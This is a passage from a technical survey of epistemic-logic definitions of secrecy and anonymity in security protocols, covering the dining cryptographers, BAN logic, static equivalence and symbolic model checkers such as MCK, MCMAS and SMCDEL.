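The third requirement is the strongest. Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, give a general version that protects everything about an agent. Agent i maintains *total secrecy* with respect to an observer j if

I ⊨ ¬K_j φ, for every nontrivial φ that depends only on i's local state

A fact φ is nontrivial if it is false at some point of the system. It depends only on i's local state if i always knows whether φ is true. The formula means that j can never rule out any local state that i has anywhere in the system.

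Minimal anonymity requires the same thing of a single fact, θ(i, a). It is therefore a special case of total secrecy whenever θ(i, a) is nontrivial and depends only on i's local state. This holds at the dinner because each diner's "I paid" bit is part of her local state from the start. In other systems, whether i acts may depend on a message from another agent, and then total secrecy does not cover θ(i, a). Total anonymity does not follow from total secrecy either, as Halpern and O'Neill point out, because it requires that j not know that some other agent i′ is innocent, which is generally a fact about i′ rather than i.

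Total secrecy is too strong for almost any real system. Cryptographer 1's local state includes the coin c01, which cryptographer 0 also sees, so the dinner fails at once. Halpern and O'Neill therefore let the modeller choose which part of the local state to protect. If that part is a key, the requirement becomes

I ⊨ P_j (key = n), for every possible value n

The dinner fails this version too, even if the only secret is cryptographer 1's "I paid" bit. When the NSA pays, cryptographer 0 learns that cryptographer 1 did not. This doesn't violate anonymity, which is required only for people who did pay.

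Clocks cause a different problem. If i's local state includes the time and j has a clock, j can rule out every state that i has at other times. One solution is to compare only points at the same time, which Halpern and O'Neill call *synchronous secrecy*. They also recommend assuming perfect recall when proving secrecy.

Like the non-probabilistic definitions of anonymity, these formulas don't take likelihood into account. In Halpern and O'Neill's example, the system normally shows Alice the word that Bob typed. If a cosmic ray hits the system, she sees a random word instead. Bob has synchronous secrecy no matter how rare cosmic rays are, because he could have typed any word, whatever Alice sees. The probabilistic version of synchronous secrecy rules this out by requiring Alice's probabilities for Bob's state to be the same whatever she sees.

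### A ciphertext can fix its contents

At the dinner, an announcement does not reveal who paid because the hidden coin could have landed either way. Ordinary encryption usually leaves no such alternative. Suppose the attacker intercepts a ciphertext c = {m}_k, where {m}_k is the message m encrypted with the key k. *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella, 2017) describes the case where no other message and key produce c. The equation c = {m}_k is then a mathematical fact and true in every run, so the attacker knows it under the plain definition of knowledge.

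So the attacker "knows" both the message and the key as soon as it sees one ciphertext, even though it could never compute either. Logicians call this problem *logical omniscience*, and it also arises with the product of two large primes. It would make the definition useless for most protocols, because every encrypted message would count as public.

One repair keeps the definition of K_i but changes which local states look alike. As Pucella describes it, the same token, □, replaces every ciphertext that the attacker cannot decrypt. If the attacker has k1 but not k2, and has received {m1}_k1 and {m2}_k2, its local state becomes {m1}_k1, □. A run in which the second message contained something else now looks the same to the attacker, so it no longer knows m2.

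This only works if the model contains such a run. If the model has only one state in which the attacker receives a ciphertext, the attacker "knows" the contents even if it cannot open the ciphertext, because the model has no other state to compare that one with. Pucella's *richness condition* therefore requires that, for every ciphertext the attacker cannot open, there is another state in which it received a different message under a different key.

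The token can also hide too much. Someone who receives the same ciphertext twice can see that it is the same without knowing what it contains, but □, □ could also stand for two different ciphertexts. Pucella mentions giving each ciphertext its own token, but those tokens must not identify the contents across runs, or the original problem returns.

### What the attacker can derive

A more common approach avoids comparing runs altogether. Let H be the set of messages that the attacker has received or intercepted. The set of messages it can read, Analyzed(H), is the smallest set that satisfies three rules:

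1. Every message in H is in Analyzed(H).
2. If a pair (m1, m2) is in Analyzed(H), so are m1 and m2.
3. If {m}_k and k are both in Analyzed(H), so is m.

Pucella compares a plain message to a stone and an encrypted one to a locked box. The attacker has the box, but can get the stone inside only if it also has the key. Suppose H contains {k2}_k1, {m}_k2 and k1. The attacker opens the first message with k1, finds k2, and uses it to read m. Without k1, it could read neither k2 nor m.

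A key is secret in the first sense if it never enters this set. To check this, a program needs only the messages that the attacker has in each execution, so key secrecy is one of the safety properties that practical tools check instead of knowledge. Under the richness condition, the two approaches agree in an important case, because the attacker can derive m exactly when it knows, in the model with tokens, that m is part of a message it has received.

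The attacker may also build new messages by pairing and encrypting what it has. Some definitions therefore count a message as known if the attacker can send it. Pucella warns that this is tricky, because anyone can in principle type any password. Unless the modeller restricts guessing, the attacker can send any message, so no message counts as secret.

Derivability applies to messages, but participants also need to know facts. In one protocol that Pucella analyses, an attacker called Trudy answers Alice in Betty's name, and Alice ends up with a new key that Betty has never received. Trudy cannot derive the key, so it is still secret. But the exchange was meant to let Alice know that Betty has the key, and Alice has no way of knowing whether she does. "Alice knows that Betty has the key" means that Betty has the key in every run that Alice considers possible, so we cannot express it by looking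 only at the messages Alice holds.

### An encrypted vote

Derivability can also miss a leak of the secret itself. Dreier gives an example in which a voter chooses "Yes" or "No", encrypts her choice v with the server's public key pk(k), and sends the result, enc(v, pk(k)). Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the server has the private key k needed to decrypt. Suppose the encryption is *deterministic*, meaning that the same message and key always give the same ciphertext.

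The attacker intercepts the ciphertext c and cannot derive k, so it cannot decrypt the vote. Instead it does the following:

1. It encrypts "Yes" with the public key.
2. It compares the result with c.
3. If they are equal, the vote was "Yes". If they differ, it was "No".

The key is still secret, but the attacker has learned which of the two possible votes is in c. Asking whether the attacker can derive the word "Yes" would not have revealed this, because anyone can write both words.

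To catch this, we can ask whether the attacker can tell two situations apart. Cortier, Rusinowitch and Zălinescu (2007), in *Relating two standard notions of secrecy*, define a *test* as an equation between two messages that the attacker can compute from what it has. Two sequences of messages are *statically equivalent* if exactly the same tests come out true for both. In the vote, the test is

enc(Yes, pk(k)) = c

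The attacker tells two situations apart by finding a relation between messages that holds in only one of them. If a relation holds when the voter chose "Yes" but not when she chose "No", the two situations are not equivalent. By contrast, *DeepSec* (2022) explains that one random key on its own is statically equivalent to another, because both look like random bits to an outsider.

A secret is *strongly secret* if replacing it with any other value gives a statically equivalent situation. The voting system can achieve this by adding fresh randomness r to each encryption, so that c = enc(v, pk(k), r). When the attacker encrypts "Yes" itself, it has to use different randomness, and the result differs from c whatever the vote was. The definitions give different verdicts on the two versions of the system:

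| Definition | Deterministic encryption | Randomised encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain knowledge, with c in the attacker's local state | Vote known | Vote known |
| Every unopened ciphertext replaced with □ | Vote secret | Vote secret |
| Derivability | Vote secret | Vote secret |
| Static equivalence | Vote leaks | Vote secret |

Only static equivalence matches what a real attacker could find out in both cases. But derivability is easier to check, and Cortier and colleagues prove it is sometimes enough. We put an unknown placeholder s where the vote goes and ask whether an eavesdropper can derive s. Then s is underivable exactly when it is strongly secret, provided that each encryption uses its own fresh randomness, s is not part of a key or of the randomness, and the messages contain no unfinished operations such as a decryption.

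The condition about keys matters because a key that someone has used is often not strongly secret. Suppose Alice encrypts a random number together with a public word, using s as the key. An eavesdropper cannot derive s, but given two candidate keys, it can decrypt the message with each and see which one produces the public word. If Alice had encrypted only the random number, the eavesdropper could not tell which key was right, but Cortier and colleagues note that such cases are rare in practice. This failure hardly matters for a long random key, which an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing, but an attacker can search for a key derived from a short password by testing a list of candidates.

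An eavesdropper can only compare messages, but an active attacker can also send its own and watch how the participants react. *Observational equivalence*, written P ≈ Q, means that no attacker interacting with the protocols P and Q can tell them apart. *Automated verification of selected equivalences for security protocols* (2017) uses it to define the secrecy of a yes/no value as P(true) ≈ P(false). This definition also rules out leaks through behaviour. If Bob receives a well-encrypted vote and visibly acts only when it is "Yes", the attacker learns the vote without deriving it. To extend their result to active attackers, Cortier and colleagues essentially have to assume that no participant tests the secret directly.

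Requiring P(Yes) ≈ P(No) is too strict for an actual election, because changing one vote changes the published result. The definition in *Improving Automated Symbolic Analysis for E-voting Protocols* (2017) instead has two voters exchange votes, which does not change the totals. *Existential Assertions for Voting Protocols* (2017) states the same idea in terms of runs. For any run in which one voter chose 0 and another chose 1, there must be a run with their votes swapped that the attacker cannot distinguish from it. This is close to the role interchangeability that Tsukada and colleagues use.

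Some votes can be deduced however good the protocol is. In an example from *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), Alice, Bob and Mallory vote, and the result is two for "Yes" and one for "No". Alice and Mallory can work out Bob's vote by pooling their own. The paper's definition of ballot secrecy allows people to deduce whatever follows from the result and what they already know about the votes. But if Mallory, who voted "Yes", could deduce Alice's vote without knowing Bob's, that would violate ballot secrecy.

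### From BAN logic to knowledge

*BAN logic*, named after the initials of Burrows, Abadi and Needham, who published it in 1990, is the best-known early attempt to reason about protocols in epistemic terms. Its formulas describe what honest participants may conclude and leave out the attacker. Its main operator is "believes". Other operators express that an agent once said something, that an agent sees a message, that a message is fresh (created during the current execution), or that an agent controls a fact (is an authority on it).

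Pucella works through a protocol in which Alice and Betty already share a key:

1. Alice sends Betty her name.
2. Betty replies with a *nonce*, a large random number that she has not used before.
3. Alice encrypts a secret m and the nonce with the shared key and sends them.

Before applying the logic, the analyst has to *idealise* the protocol by replacing messages with formulas that state their intended meaning. The third message becomes "m is a secret between Alice and Betty", together with the nonce. Betty believes that only she and Alice have the key, so one rule lets her conclude that Alice said this. The nonce is fresh, so the message must be too. Another rule then gives "Betty believes that Alice believes that m is their secret". If Betty also regards Alice as an authority on whether m is secret, Betty believes it too.

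The step from what Alice said to what she believes uses what Pucella calls an honesty rule: agents send a formula only if they believe it. Honesty is an assumption of the analysis, as it is in the model of communicating robots.

Some critics of BAN logic objected to idealisation, which depends on the analyst's judgement of what each message means. A deeper problem was that the logic had rules for deriving formulas but no semantics tied to the protocol's executions, so nothing determined when "Betty believes F" was true. An attack would show up only as a belief that the analyst failed to derive. BAN also assumed that a good key stays good throughout the protocol, which rules out analysing protocols that leak it.

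Abadi and Tuttle gave BAN a semantics in 1991, but Syverson and van Oorschot later showed that it did not support a central rule of the logic, which lets Betty conclude that Alice said something. The difficulty arises with nested encryption. Suppose Alice receives a locked box, opens it with her key, and finds another box that she cannot open. If she forwards the outer box, she knows that it contains this particular inner box, but not what the inner box contains. Halpern and colleagues show that the rule holds if "Alice said m" requires only that Alice know which inner box she is sending, and can fail if it requires her to know what that box contains.

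In their own semantics, Halpern and colleagues distinguish a *string*, the sequence of symbols sent over the network, from a *term*, which describes how someone built the message. The attacker knows which string it received, but may not know which term the string represents. To model this, they add mathematically impossible runs in which the same string encrypts a different message. Because the attacker considers these runs possible, it doesn't know the plaintext, even under the ordinary definition of K_i. If the attacker has the decryption key, or has both the message and the key needed to encrypt it, the encryption must come out the same in every run it considers possible.

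This handles the encrypted vote correctly. An attacker who has the public key and can write both words can encrypt each one, so both encryptions keep their true contents even in impossible runs. The attacker therefore knows what c contains. If c instead contains a long random message that the attacker cannot produce, the attacker cannot rule out runs in which c has other contents.

Halpern and colleagues then translate BAN's operators into knowledge and probability. The modeller picks out a set of *good* runs, such as those in which no attacker happens to guess a nonce. "i believes F" becomes

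¬K_i⁰ ¬good ∧ K_i⁰ (good ⇒ F)

where K_i⁰ p means that i knows that p has probability 1 given its information. In other words, i is sure that F holds if the run is good, and has not dismissed the possibility that it is. Without the first half, an agent that was sure the run was bad would believe everything. Unlike knowledge, belief in this sense can be false, because the run may turn out not to be good. What an agent believes thus depends on which runs the modeller counts as good.

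In the same translation, k is a good key for i and j if both can extract it and nobody else can. This is secrecy in the first sense, and a protocol with a key server needs a different definition, because the server also has the key. Honesty becomes an explicit condition on the system, requiring an agent to believe that whatever it says will still be true when the message arrives. Halpern and colleagues prove that the translated BAN rules hold under such conditions. They admit that this alone proves little, since the rules would also hold if every BAN formula were translated as "true". The better argument for their translation is that it gives each operator a meaning that analysts can examine and change. It also makes idealisation unnecessary, because the analyst works with the runs that the protocol generates. The analyst must still specify, as an input to the model, what an attacker with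 limited computing power can extract.

### Names are rarely secret

Since derivability is easy to check, it is tempting to use it for anonymity as well. Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, reviewed 53 recent papers that used ProVerif or Tamarin, two widely used tools for checking protocols against a symbolic attacker. They define confidentiality and anonymity almost identically:

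- Confidentiality: secret(x) ⇒ ¬K(x), for every x
- Anonymity: actor(B, id) ⇒ ¬K(id), for every B and id

Here actor(B, id) means that B is a legitimate participant with identifier id. K(x) means the attacker has the value x, so unlike K_i p, it applies to a piece of data, not a fact.

The definition of confidentiality works well for keys. The definition of anonymity makes sense if the identifier is a secret, such as a random number stored in a device, that the protocol is supposed to keep off the network. But the three cryptographers know each other's names, so by this definition their dinner provides no anonymity, even with fair coins.

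The definition can also be satisfied when everyone knows who acted. Suppose each diner has a secret serial number that she never sends, and everybody knows that coin c12 always lands heads. No attacker can derive a serial number, so the formula holds, but cryptographer 0 can tell which of her colleagues paid.

In both cases the identifier is the wrong thing to hide. We can instead state anonymity as an equivalence. Tudorache and colleagues do this for *unlinkability*, which requires that an observer cannot tell two sessions by the same participant from two sessions by different ones. They write it as P(s) | P(s) ≈ P(s) | P(t), where the bar means that the sessions run side by side. For the dinner, we would compare the protocol in which cryptographer 1 pays with the one in which cryptographer 2 pays, and give the attacker everything that cryptographer 0 sees, including all three names. The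 attacker cannot tell the two apart if the coins are fair, but it can if c12 always falls on heads.

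## How does a model checker work out what an agent knows?

For a small protocol, we can apply the definition of knowledge by hand. We list every run, group the runs that look the same to an agent, and check whether the fact is true in every run of a group.

In eight of the three-diner protocol's 32 runs, both of cryptographer 0's coins land on 1. The announcements then sort the eight runs into six groups:

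| Announcements | Runs in the group |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 paid, c12 = 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 paid, c12 = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | NSA paid, c12 = 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | NSA paid, c12 = 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 paid, c12 = 0; 2 paid, c12 = 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 paid, c12 = 1; 2 paid, c12 = 0 |

The other three combinations of her coins give the same pattern, so there are 16 groups of one run and 8 groups of two. Each pair contains one run in which 1 paid and one in which 2 paid, because changing the payer from 1 to 2 flips both of their announcements and turning over c12 flips them back.

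We can now read off whether the protocol meets its requirement, which van der Meyden writes for cryptographer 0 as

¬paid_0 ⇒ K_0(¬paid_1 ∧ ¬paid_2) ∨ (K_0(paid_1 ∨ paid_2) ∧ ¬K_0 paid_1 ∧ ¬K_0 paid_2)

In the eight runs where she paid, the formula is true because its condition fails. In the eight runs where the NSA paid, each run is the only one in its group, so she knows that neither colleague paid. In each of the eight pairs, a colleague paid in both runs, but paid_1 is false in one run and paid_2 is false in the other, so she knows that a colleague paid but not which one. The formula is therefore true in all 32 runs.

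To check what another cryptographer knows, we regroup the runs by what that cryptographer sees. For a nested formula such as K_1 ¬K_0 paid_1, we first use cryptographer 0's groups to mark the runs where ¬K_0 paid_1 is true. The full formula is then true in a run if every run in cryptographer 1's group for that run is marked.

A model checker needs a shorter method than going through every run, because n diners produce (n + 1) × 2ⁿ runs. In a protocol with several steps, the number of runs can also grow exponentially with the number of steps.

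### Following the possibilities step by step

van der Meyden and Su (2004), in *Symbolic Model Checking the Knowledge of the Dining Cryptographers*, introduced an algorithm for a single agent with perfect recall. Huang, Luo and van der Meyden (2011), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge*, extended it to probabilities and added the extension to MCK. The algorithm doesn't keep whole runs. It only keeps track of which observations the agent could have made so far and which state the system could be in now.

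One of van der Meyden's test cases, the *one-time pad*, is a smaller example than the dinner. Alice and Bob share a string of random key bits, and Alice XORs each bit of her message with a fresh key bit. An eavesdropper, Eve, sees only the channel, a single variable that each new encrypted bit overwrites. Suppose Alice instead uses the same key bit r to encrypt two message bits, m0 and m1. The channel starts at 0, then holds m0 ⊕ r, and finally m1 ⊕ r. There are eight possible initial states, one for each choice of m0, m1 and r. Each state also records which step Alice has reached.

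Let T_k(o_0…o_k, s) be 1 if there is a run in which agent i observes o_0…o_k and the system is in state s after k steps, and 0 otherwise. Two equations determine it:

T_0(o_0, s) = (s is an initial state) ∧ (O_i(s) = o_0)

T_(k+1)(o_0…o_(k+1), s) = ∃t: T_k(o_0…o_k, t) ∧ (s can follow t) ∧ (O_i(s) = o_(k+1))

A state is possible now if it can follow a state that was possible one step ago and matches what the agent has just observed.

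Suppose Eve sees 0, 1, 0. At the start, all eight states are possible. The 1 rules out the four in which m0 = r. The final 0 rules out two more, in which m1 ≠ r. The two remaining states have (m0, m1, r) = (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0).

To evaluate a formula φ, the algorithm computes a second function, T_k^φ, which is 1 if the state is possible and φ is true there. For a basic fact it looks at the state, and for "and" and "not" it combines the results for the parts. The clause for knowledge is

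T_k^(K_i φ)(o_0…o_k, s) = T_k(o_0…o_k, s) ∧ ∀t: (T_k(o_0…o_k, t) ⇒ T_k^φ(o_0…o_k, t))

The agent knows φ if φ is true in every state that fits the agent's observations. The message bits m0 and m1 differ in both of Eve's remaining states, so she knows that they differ, although she does not know the value of either. For the whole protocol, φ holds after d steps if T_d ⇒ T_d^φ for every sequence of observations and every state.

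The algorithm saves work because "∃t" discards the previous state after it is used, so runs that lead to the same state with the same observations count as one possibility.

For probabilities, the algorithm replaces "possible" with "how likely". Let match(s, o) be 1 if the agent observes o in state s, and 0 otherwise. Then

P_0(o_0, s) = Pr(s is the initial state) × match(s, o_0)

P_(k+1)(o_0…o_(k+1), s) = Σ_t P_k(o_0…o_k, t) × Pr(s follows t) × match(s, o_(k+1))

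The agent's probability for φ is the sum of P_k over the states where φ is true, divided by the sum over all states, with the observations held fixed.

In the earlier dinner with the weighted coin, c12 lands on 1 with probability 0.9, and we assume that the four possible payers are equally likely. Cryptographer 0 sees two 1s and hears 0, 0, 1. The state in which cryptographer 1 paid has probability ¼ × ½ × ½ × 0.1 = 0.00625, and the state in which cryptographer 2 paid has probability ¼ × ½ × ½ × 0.9 = 0.05625. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0625, gives 0.1 and 0.9, as before. Huang and colleagues also let formulas refer to an agent's initial probabilities, so MCK can check conditional anonymity.

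### Storing the table as a diagram

T_k is still a table, and each additional true/false variable doubles its length, so MCK stores it as a *binary decision diagram* (BDD). The table can be drawn as a tree that tests one variable at each level and ends in a 0 or a 1. The BDD is this tree with all identical subtrees merged, and with any test removed if its two branches then lead to the same place.

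For the XOR of 20 bits, the full tree has 1,048,575 tests. But only one fact about the bits already tested matters, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so after merging, each level below the first needs only two tests, making 39 in total. A program can also apply "and", "not", "for some" and "for all" directly to the diagrams, so it can compute T_k without writing out the table. For P_k, the diagrams end in probabilities instead of 0 and 1.

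The order of the tests can greatly affect how much a diagram shrinks. Suppose a diagram checks whether two 20-bit strings are equal, as a model checker does when it compares two local states. If the diagram tests the first bit of each string, then the second bit of each, and so on, it needs 60 tests. If it tests all of the first string before the second, it needs a separate branch for each of the 2²⁰ possible first strings. Finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always succeeds, so tools rely on rules of thumb.

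Huang and colleagues measured how well this works. One test case was an *oblivious transfer* protocol, which lets Bob obtain one of Alice's two messages without her learning which. Each extra bit in the messages multiplies the number of states by 128, but the running time doubled only about every four bits. The largest model had more than 10⁷³ states. For three to six dining cryptographers, however, the running time still grew exponentially, and they found it less clear that the diagrams had helped much.

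### One agent at a fixed time

The algorithm works only for formulas about what one agent knows after a fixed number of steps. T_k records only that agent's observations, so it can't be used to work out what Eve knows about Bob's knowledge. Huang and van der Meyden, in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, describe a multi-agent version that keeps the whole sequence of states. Its diagrams need d + 1 copies of every variable for a protocol with d steps.

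They also describe a way to check that one agent never learns a secret, however long the protocol runs. MCK follows the set of states the agent considers possible, which for Eve shrank from eight to four to two, and works out how each possible observation would change it. It stops when no new sets appear. A system with N states can produce up to 2ᴺ such sets, so the method is practical only if few of them occur.

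The computation needed rises quickly as formulas become more general. *Common knowledge* means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under perfect recall, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case if formulas can freely combine common knowledge with statements about time. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) gives the precise complexity of model checking for the main logics of knowledge and time. With perfect recall, the complexity is an exponential of an exponential and so on, with more levels the more often a formula switches between different agents' knowledge.

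The dinner's requirement fits the restriction because it needs one formula per diner, checked after the last announcement. Formulas of the form "c ⇔ K_i φ" also fit, where c is a condition that agent i can test from its own observations. A model checker can use such a formula to confirm that a program acts exactly when the agent has the knowledge it needs.

MCK can also search for the condition c. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) used this search on protocols in which computers must agree on a value even if some of them crash. It found that some published protocols keep waiting after the computers know enough to decide. The search was feasible only for small models.

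### How much the tools let an agent remember

According to the University of New South Wales (UNSW), whose researchers developed MCK, the tool supports all three kinds of local state introduced earlier. It also offers a second form of perfect recall, in which the agent notices time passing only when its observation changes. The agent therefore remembers the order of its observations but not how long each one lasted.

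MCMAS, a widely used model checker for systems of several agents, works out what an agent knows from only the agent's current local state, which simplifies the calculation. The program finds every state the system can reach and groups these states by what the agent currently observes. It must leave out unreachable states because they would add possibilities that the agent can exclude, which could make a leaky protocol look secure. MCMAS gives agents a weaker memory, but it can handle several agents and formulas with operators such as "always" and "eventually" without a fixed number of steps.

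But this kind of check misses Alice's mistake with the one-time pad. Suppose again that the channel shows 0, 1, 0:

| Eve's local state | States she considers possible at the end | Does she know whether m0 = m1? |
|---|---|---|
| Current channel value | 16 | No |
| Current channel value and time | 4 | No |
| All channel values so far | 2 | Yes |

If Eve sees only the final 0, she cannot tell which step Alice has reached. If she also has a clock, she can narrow the possibilities to the four final states in which m1 = r, but m0 can still be 0 or 1. She must also remember the earlier 1 to work out that the message bits differ. The formula "Eve does not know whether m0 = m1" is therefore true under the first two assumptions and false under perfect recall.

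An MCMAS user could fix this by giving Eve a variable that stores the first encrypted bit, but would have to realise beforehand that the bit is worth remembering. The missing memory is less of a problem when the requirement is that the diners *do* know whether one of them paid, because remembering more would not take that knowledge away.

### Announcements that remove possibilities

DEMO and SMCDEL use *dynamic epistemic logic*, whose formulas describe what is true after an event such as an announcement. The model starts with a set of possible states, and a truthful public announcement removes every state where it would be false.

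At the dinner, the 32 combinations of payer and coins are the initial states. The announcements 0, 0, 1 rule out 26 of them and leave six, two for each diner who might have paid. Cryptographer 0 did not pay and sees two coins that are both 1. Two of the six states fit those facts, and cryptographer 0 cannot tell them apart. They are the same two as in the list of runs.

States removed by an announcement never return, so agents do not forget what they have heard. In *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) describe how the model keeps a copy of the old value when an event changes a variable. An agent who could see the old value can still use it, so Eve would remember her first encrypted bit.

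DEMO lists the states one by one, whereas SMCDEL describes them with a formula θ, stored as a BDD. van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, show that knowledge then becomes an ordinary "for all":

K_i φ is equivalent to ∀(variables that i does not observe): (θ ⇒ φ)

Cryptographer 0 does not observe paid_1, paid_2 or c12. After the announcements 0, 0, 1, only the values (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) for these variables satisfy θ. In the second, paid_1 is false, so K_0 paid_1 is false.

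van Benthem and colleagues compared SMCDEL with DEMO-S5, an optimised successor to DEMO, on a puzzle in which children work out whether their own foreheads are muddy from the fact that nobody else knows yet. SMCDEL handled 40 children in less than a second, while DEMO-S5 soon became too slow. When SMCDEL had to start from an explicit list of states, it lost most of its advantage, which suggests that building the list was the slow part. DEMO-S5 was faster on a puzzle about the sum and product of two hidden numbers, because BDDs for multiplication tend to be large.

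Storing the model as a BDD does not remove the difficulty in general. Behnke and colleagues prove that checking a knowledge formula on such a model is PSPACE-complete, even without announcements. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and every known method for such problems can take exponential time. If the model is stored as an explicit list, the time grows only polynomially with the length of the list, but the list can be exponentially long.

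The proof uses the same translation of knowledge into "for all". Suppose each agent has a different block of variables it cannot see. Then K_1 P_2 K_3 P_4 φ means that for all values of the first block, there are values of the second such that, for all values of the third, there are values of the fourth that make φ true. Deciding whether statements of this form are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. For practical work, Behnke and colleagues recommend describing a system directly in the compact form, so that the long list never has to be built.

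### Leaving out irrelevant variables

Under perfect recall, the agent's observations at every step become separate variables in the diagram. According to van der Meyden, BDD methods can usually handle about 100 to 200 variables. Van der Meyden therefore added a step that removes variables before MCK builds the diagram.

The three-diner program has 48 variables if we count each one separately at each of four moments. Van der Meyden and Su's algorithm needs a diagram with 24 variables, and the new step reduces this to 9. Some variables are copies, such as a coin's value after a diner has shown it to her neighbour. Others give the agent no new information. For example, Cryptographer 0 can work out her own announcement from her coins and her "I paid" bit.

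The general idea is *conditional independence*. Two sets of variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once the values in Z are fixed, every remaining possibility for X can occur together with every remaining possibility for Y. MCK builds a graph that shows which variables each variable depends on, then looks for a small set of the agent's observations that separates the other observations from the variables in the formula. It keeps this set and any observations the formula mentions, and drops the rest. Van der Meyden proves that this does not change whether the formula is true.

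When Alice uses a one-time pad correctly, the later encrypted bits are independent of the first message bit. So to check that Eve does not learn the first bit, MCK solves the same small problem however long the message is. If Alice uses the same key bit r twice, r connects the two encrypted bits in the graph, and MCK has to keep both in the problem.

The measured running times, in seconds, show how much this can help:

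| Property checked | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographer 0 cannot identify the payer among 12 diners | 2,775 | 0.05 |
| Eve does not learn the first bit of a 40-bit message | 750 | 0.07 |
| Five levels of "Alice knows that Bob knows" about a message delayed by up to 17 steps | 1,598 | 0.27 |
| Oblivious transfer, 20-bit messages: Bob does not learn the first bit of the other message | 149 | 1.09 |
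| Oblivious transfer, 20-bit messages: Bob does not learn any bit of the other message | 184 | 342 |

With the new step, MCK could check 100 diners in under ten seconds. In the last row, the step made the check slower because the formula mentions every bit of the other message, which leaves less to remove. The step still saved time on that formula for messages of up to 17 bits.

van der Meyden deliberately included examples that suit the method, and in the worst case it removes nothing. His implementation also accepts only programs without branches or loops. If a program can branch, many of its later variables depend on which branch it took, so fewer of them are independent.

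## What has checking the dining cryptographers and anonymous broadcast shown?

Chaum proved by hand in 1988 that his protocol hides the payer, so checking a single dinner by computer mostly tests the checking program. Researchers have learned more by model checking repeated runs of the protocol to send messages, a use that Chaum described only informally.

### One dinner

Van der Meyden and Su used the dining cryptographers protocol in 2004 to demonstrate their algorithm for perfect recall. They argued that earlier approaches to model checking security protocols could not verify this one, because its security is information-theoretic and does not rely on ciphers. A checker that only tests what a symbolic attacker can derive cannot detect a loss of anonymity here, because the diners' names are not secret. But Schneider and Sidiropoulos had already checked the protocol with CSP, so the argument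 does not apply to every earlier approach.

Kacprzak, Lomuscio and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing BDD and SAT based techniques for model checking Chaum's Dining Cryptographers*, report that the 2004 paper gave partial results for up to 20 diners. They compared two other tools, MCMAS and VerICS. MCMAS builds a BDD of the whole model before checking the formulas. VerICS uses *bounded model checking*, in which a solver for propositional logic checks whether a formula fails within k steps, and k is increased until the solver finds a failure or k reaches the length of the longest possible execution.

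VerICS was very fast when a formula failed early. The formula "if cryptographer 1 did not pay, she knows that another diner did" is false after a single step, and VerICS refuted it for 1,000 diners in under nine minutes. True formulas required a search to the full depth. With six diners, VerICS needed about 24 hours to confirm that a non-payer can infer from an odd number of "different" announcements that another diner paid.

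MCMAS got further with true formulas:

| Diners | Time (seconds) | Size of the state space |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.9 × 10⁷ |
| 6 | 424 | 6.5 × 10¹² |
| 8 | 8,101 | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 9 | 508 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 11 | 991 | 3.9 × 10²¹ |

Checking the protocol took sixteen times as long for eight diners as for nine, so the size of the state space is a poor guide to difficulty. That size also depends heavily on how the protocol is modelled. Lomuscio and Penczek give about 10³⁶ states for "up to 8 and more cryptographers", while Kacprzak and colleagues' model for eight has about 10¹⁶. If we count only who paid and how the coins fell, eight diners have 2,304 runs. An earlier MCMAS model stored the number of "different" announcements separately for each diner and could handle only eight diners. Kacprzak and colleagues stored it once, in a shared counter, and handled eleven.

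The shared counter does not record who announced what. At the end of the dinner, a diner in this model has only her own coins, payment and announcement, and whether the count was odd or even. The model that Lomuscio and Penczek describe also gives her only the odd or even result. She could not identify the payer from this even if coin c12 always landed on heads. These checks would therefore have passed with a rigged coin, although a real diner who heard every announcement could have identified the payer. The MCK models include every announcement, so they do test whether the coins protect the payer.

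Kacprzak and colleagues also let one diner, cryptographer 1, lie about her coins. An even count then doesn't show that the NSA paid, because a lie and a payment cancel out. They therefore checked a weaker claim: if the count is even, another diner knows that nobody at the table paid, assuming that cryptographer 1 behaved correctly. To evaluate this, the checker ignores every state in which she has lied. MCMAS confirmed the claim for up to eleven diners, but it gives the other diners no way to find out whether she lied.

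### Sending messages over several rounds

Repeating the dinner lets people broadcast messages anonymously, but two people who send at once will garble each other's bits. Chaum suggested reserving slots before sending. The first phase has one round for each slot, and anyone who wants to send picks a slot at random and inverts her announcement in that round. In the second phase, she sends her message in the slot she picked. The Herbivore system uses this scheme.

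Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden studied it with three participants, three slots and one-bit messages, which takes six rounds. Chaum's description leaves open when exactly a participant should hold back, so they wrote it as a *knowledge-based program*, in which actions can depend on what a participant knows. The main instruction for participant i in slot s is:

```
if slot_request = s and not K_i conflict(s)
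   then send message
   else send 0
```

Here conflict(s) means that at least two participants requested slot s. This version is speculative, because a participant sends unless she *knows* there is a conflict. A conservative version would let her send only if she knows there is none. Ordinary English descriptions of the protocol don't make this difference clear.

No computer can run such a program directly. What i knows depends on all the possible runs, and the possible runs depend on what participants do when they know things. Someone has to replace each K_i formula with a concrete test on what i has seen. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden did this in a loop:

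1. Guess a test v for the formula K_i φ.
2. Have MCK check whether v ⇔ K_i φ holds whenever the program uses the test.
3. If it fails, study the run that MCK returns, improve the guess and check again.

With perfect recall and formulas about the present only, there is exactly one correct behaviour to find.

The first guess was right. Before sending, a participant knows there is a conflict on a slot exactly when she requested that slot and the result of the reservation round was 0. If she had been the only one to request it, the result would have been 1.

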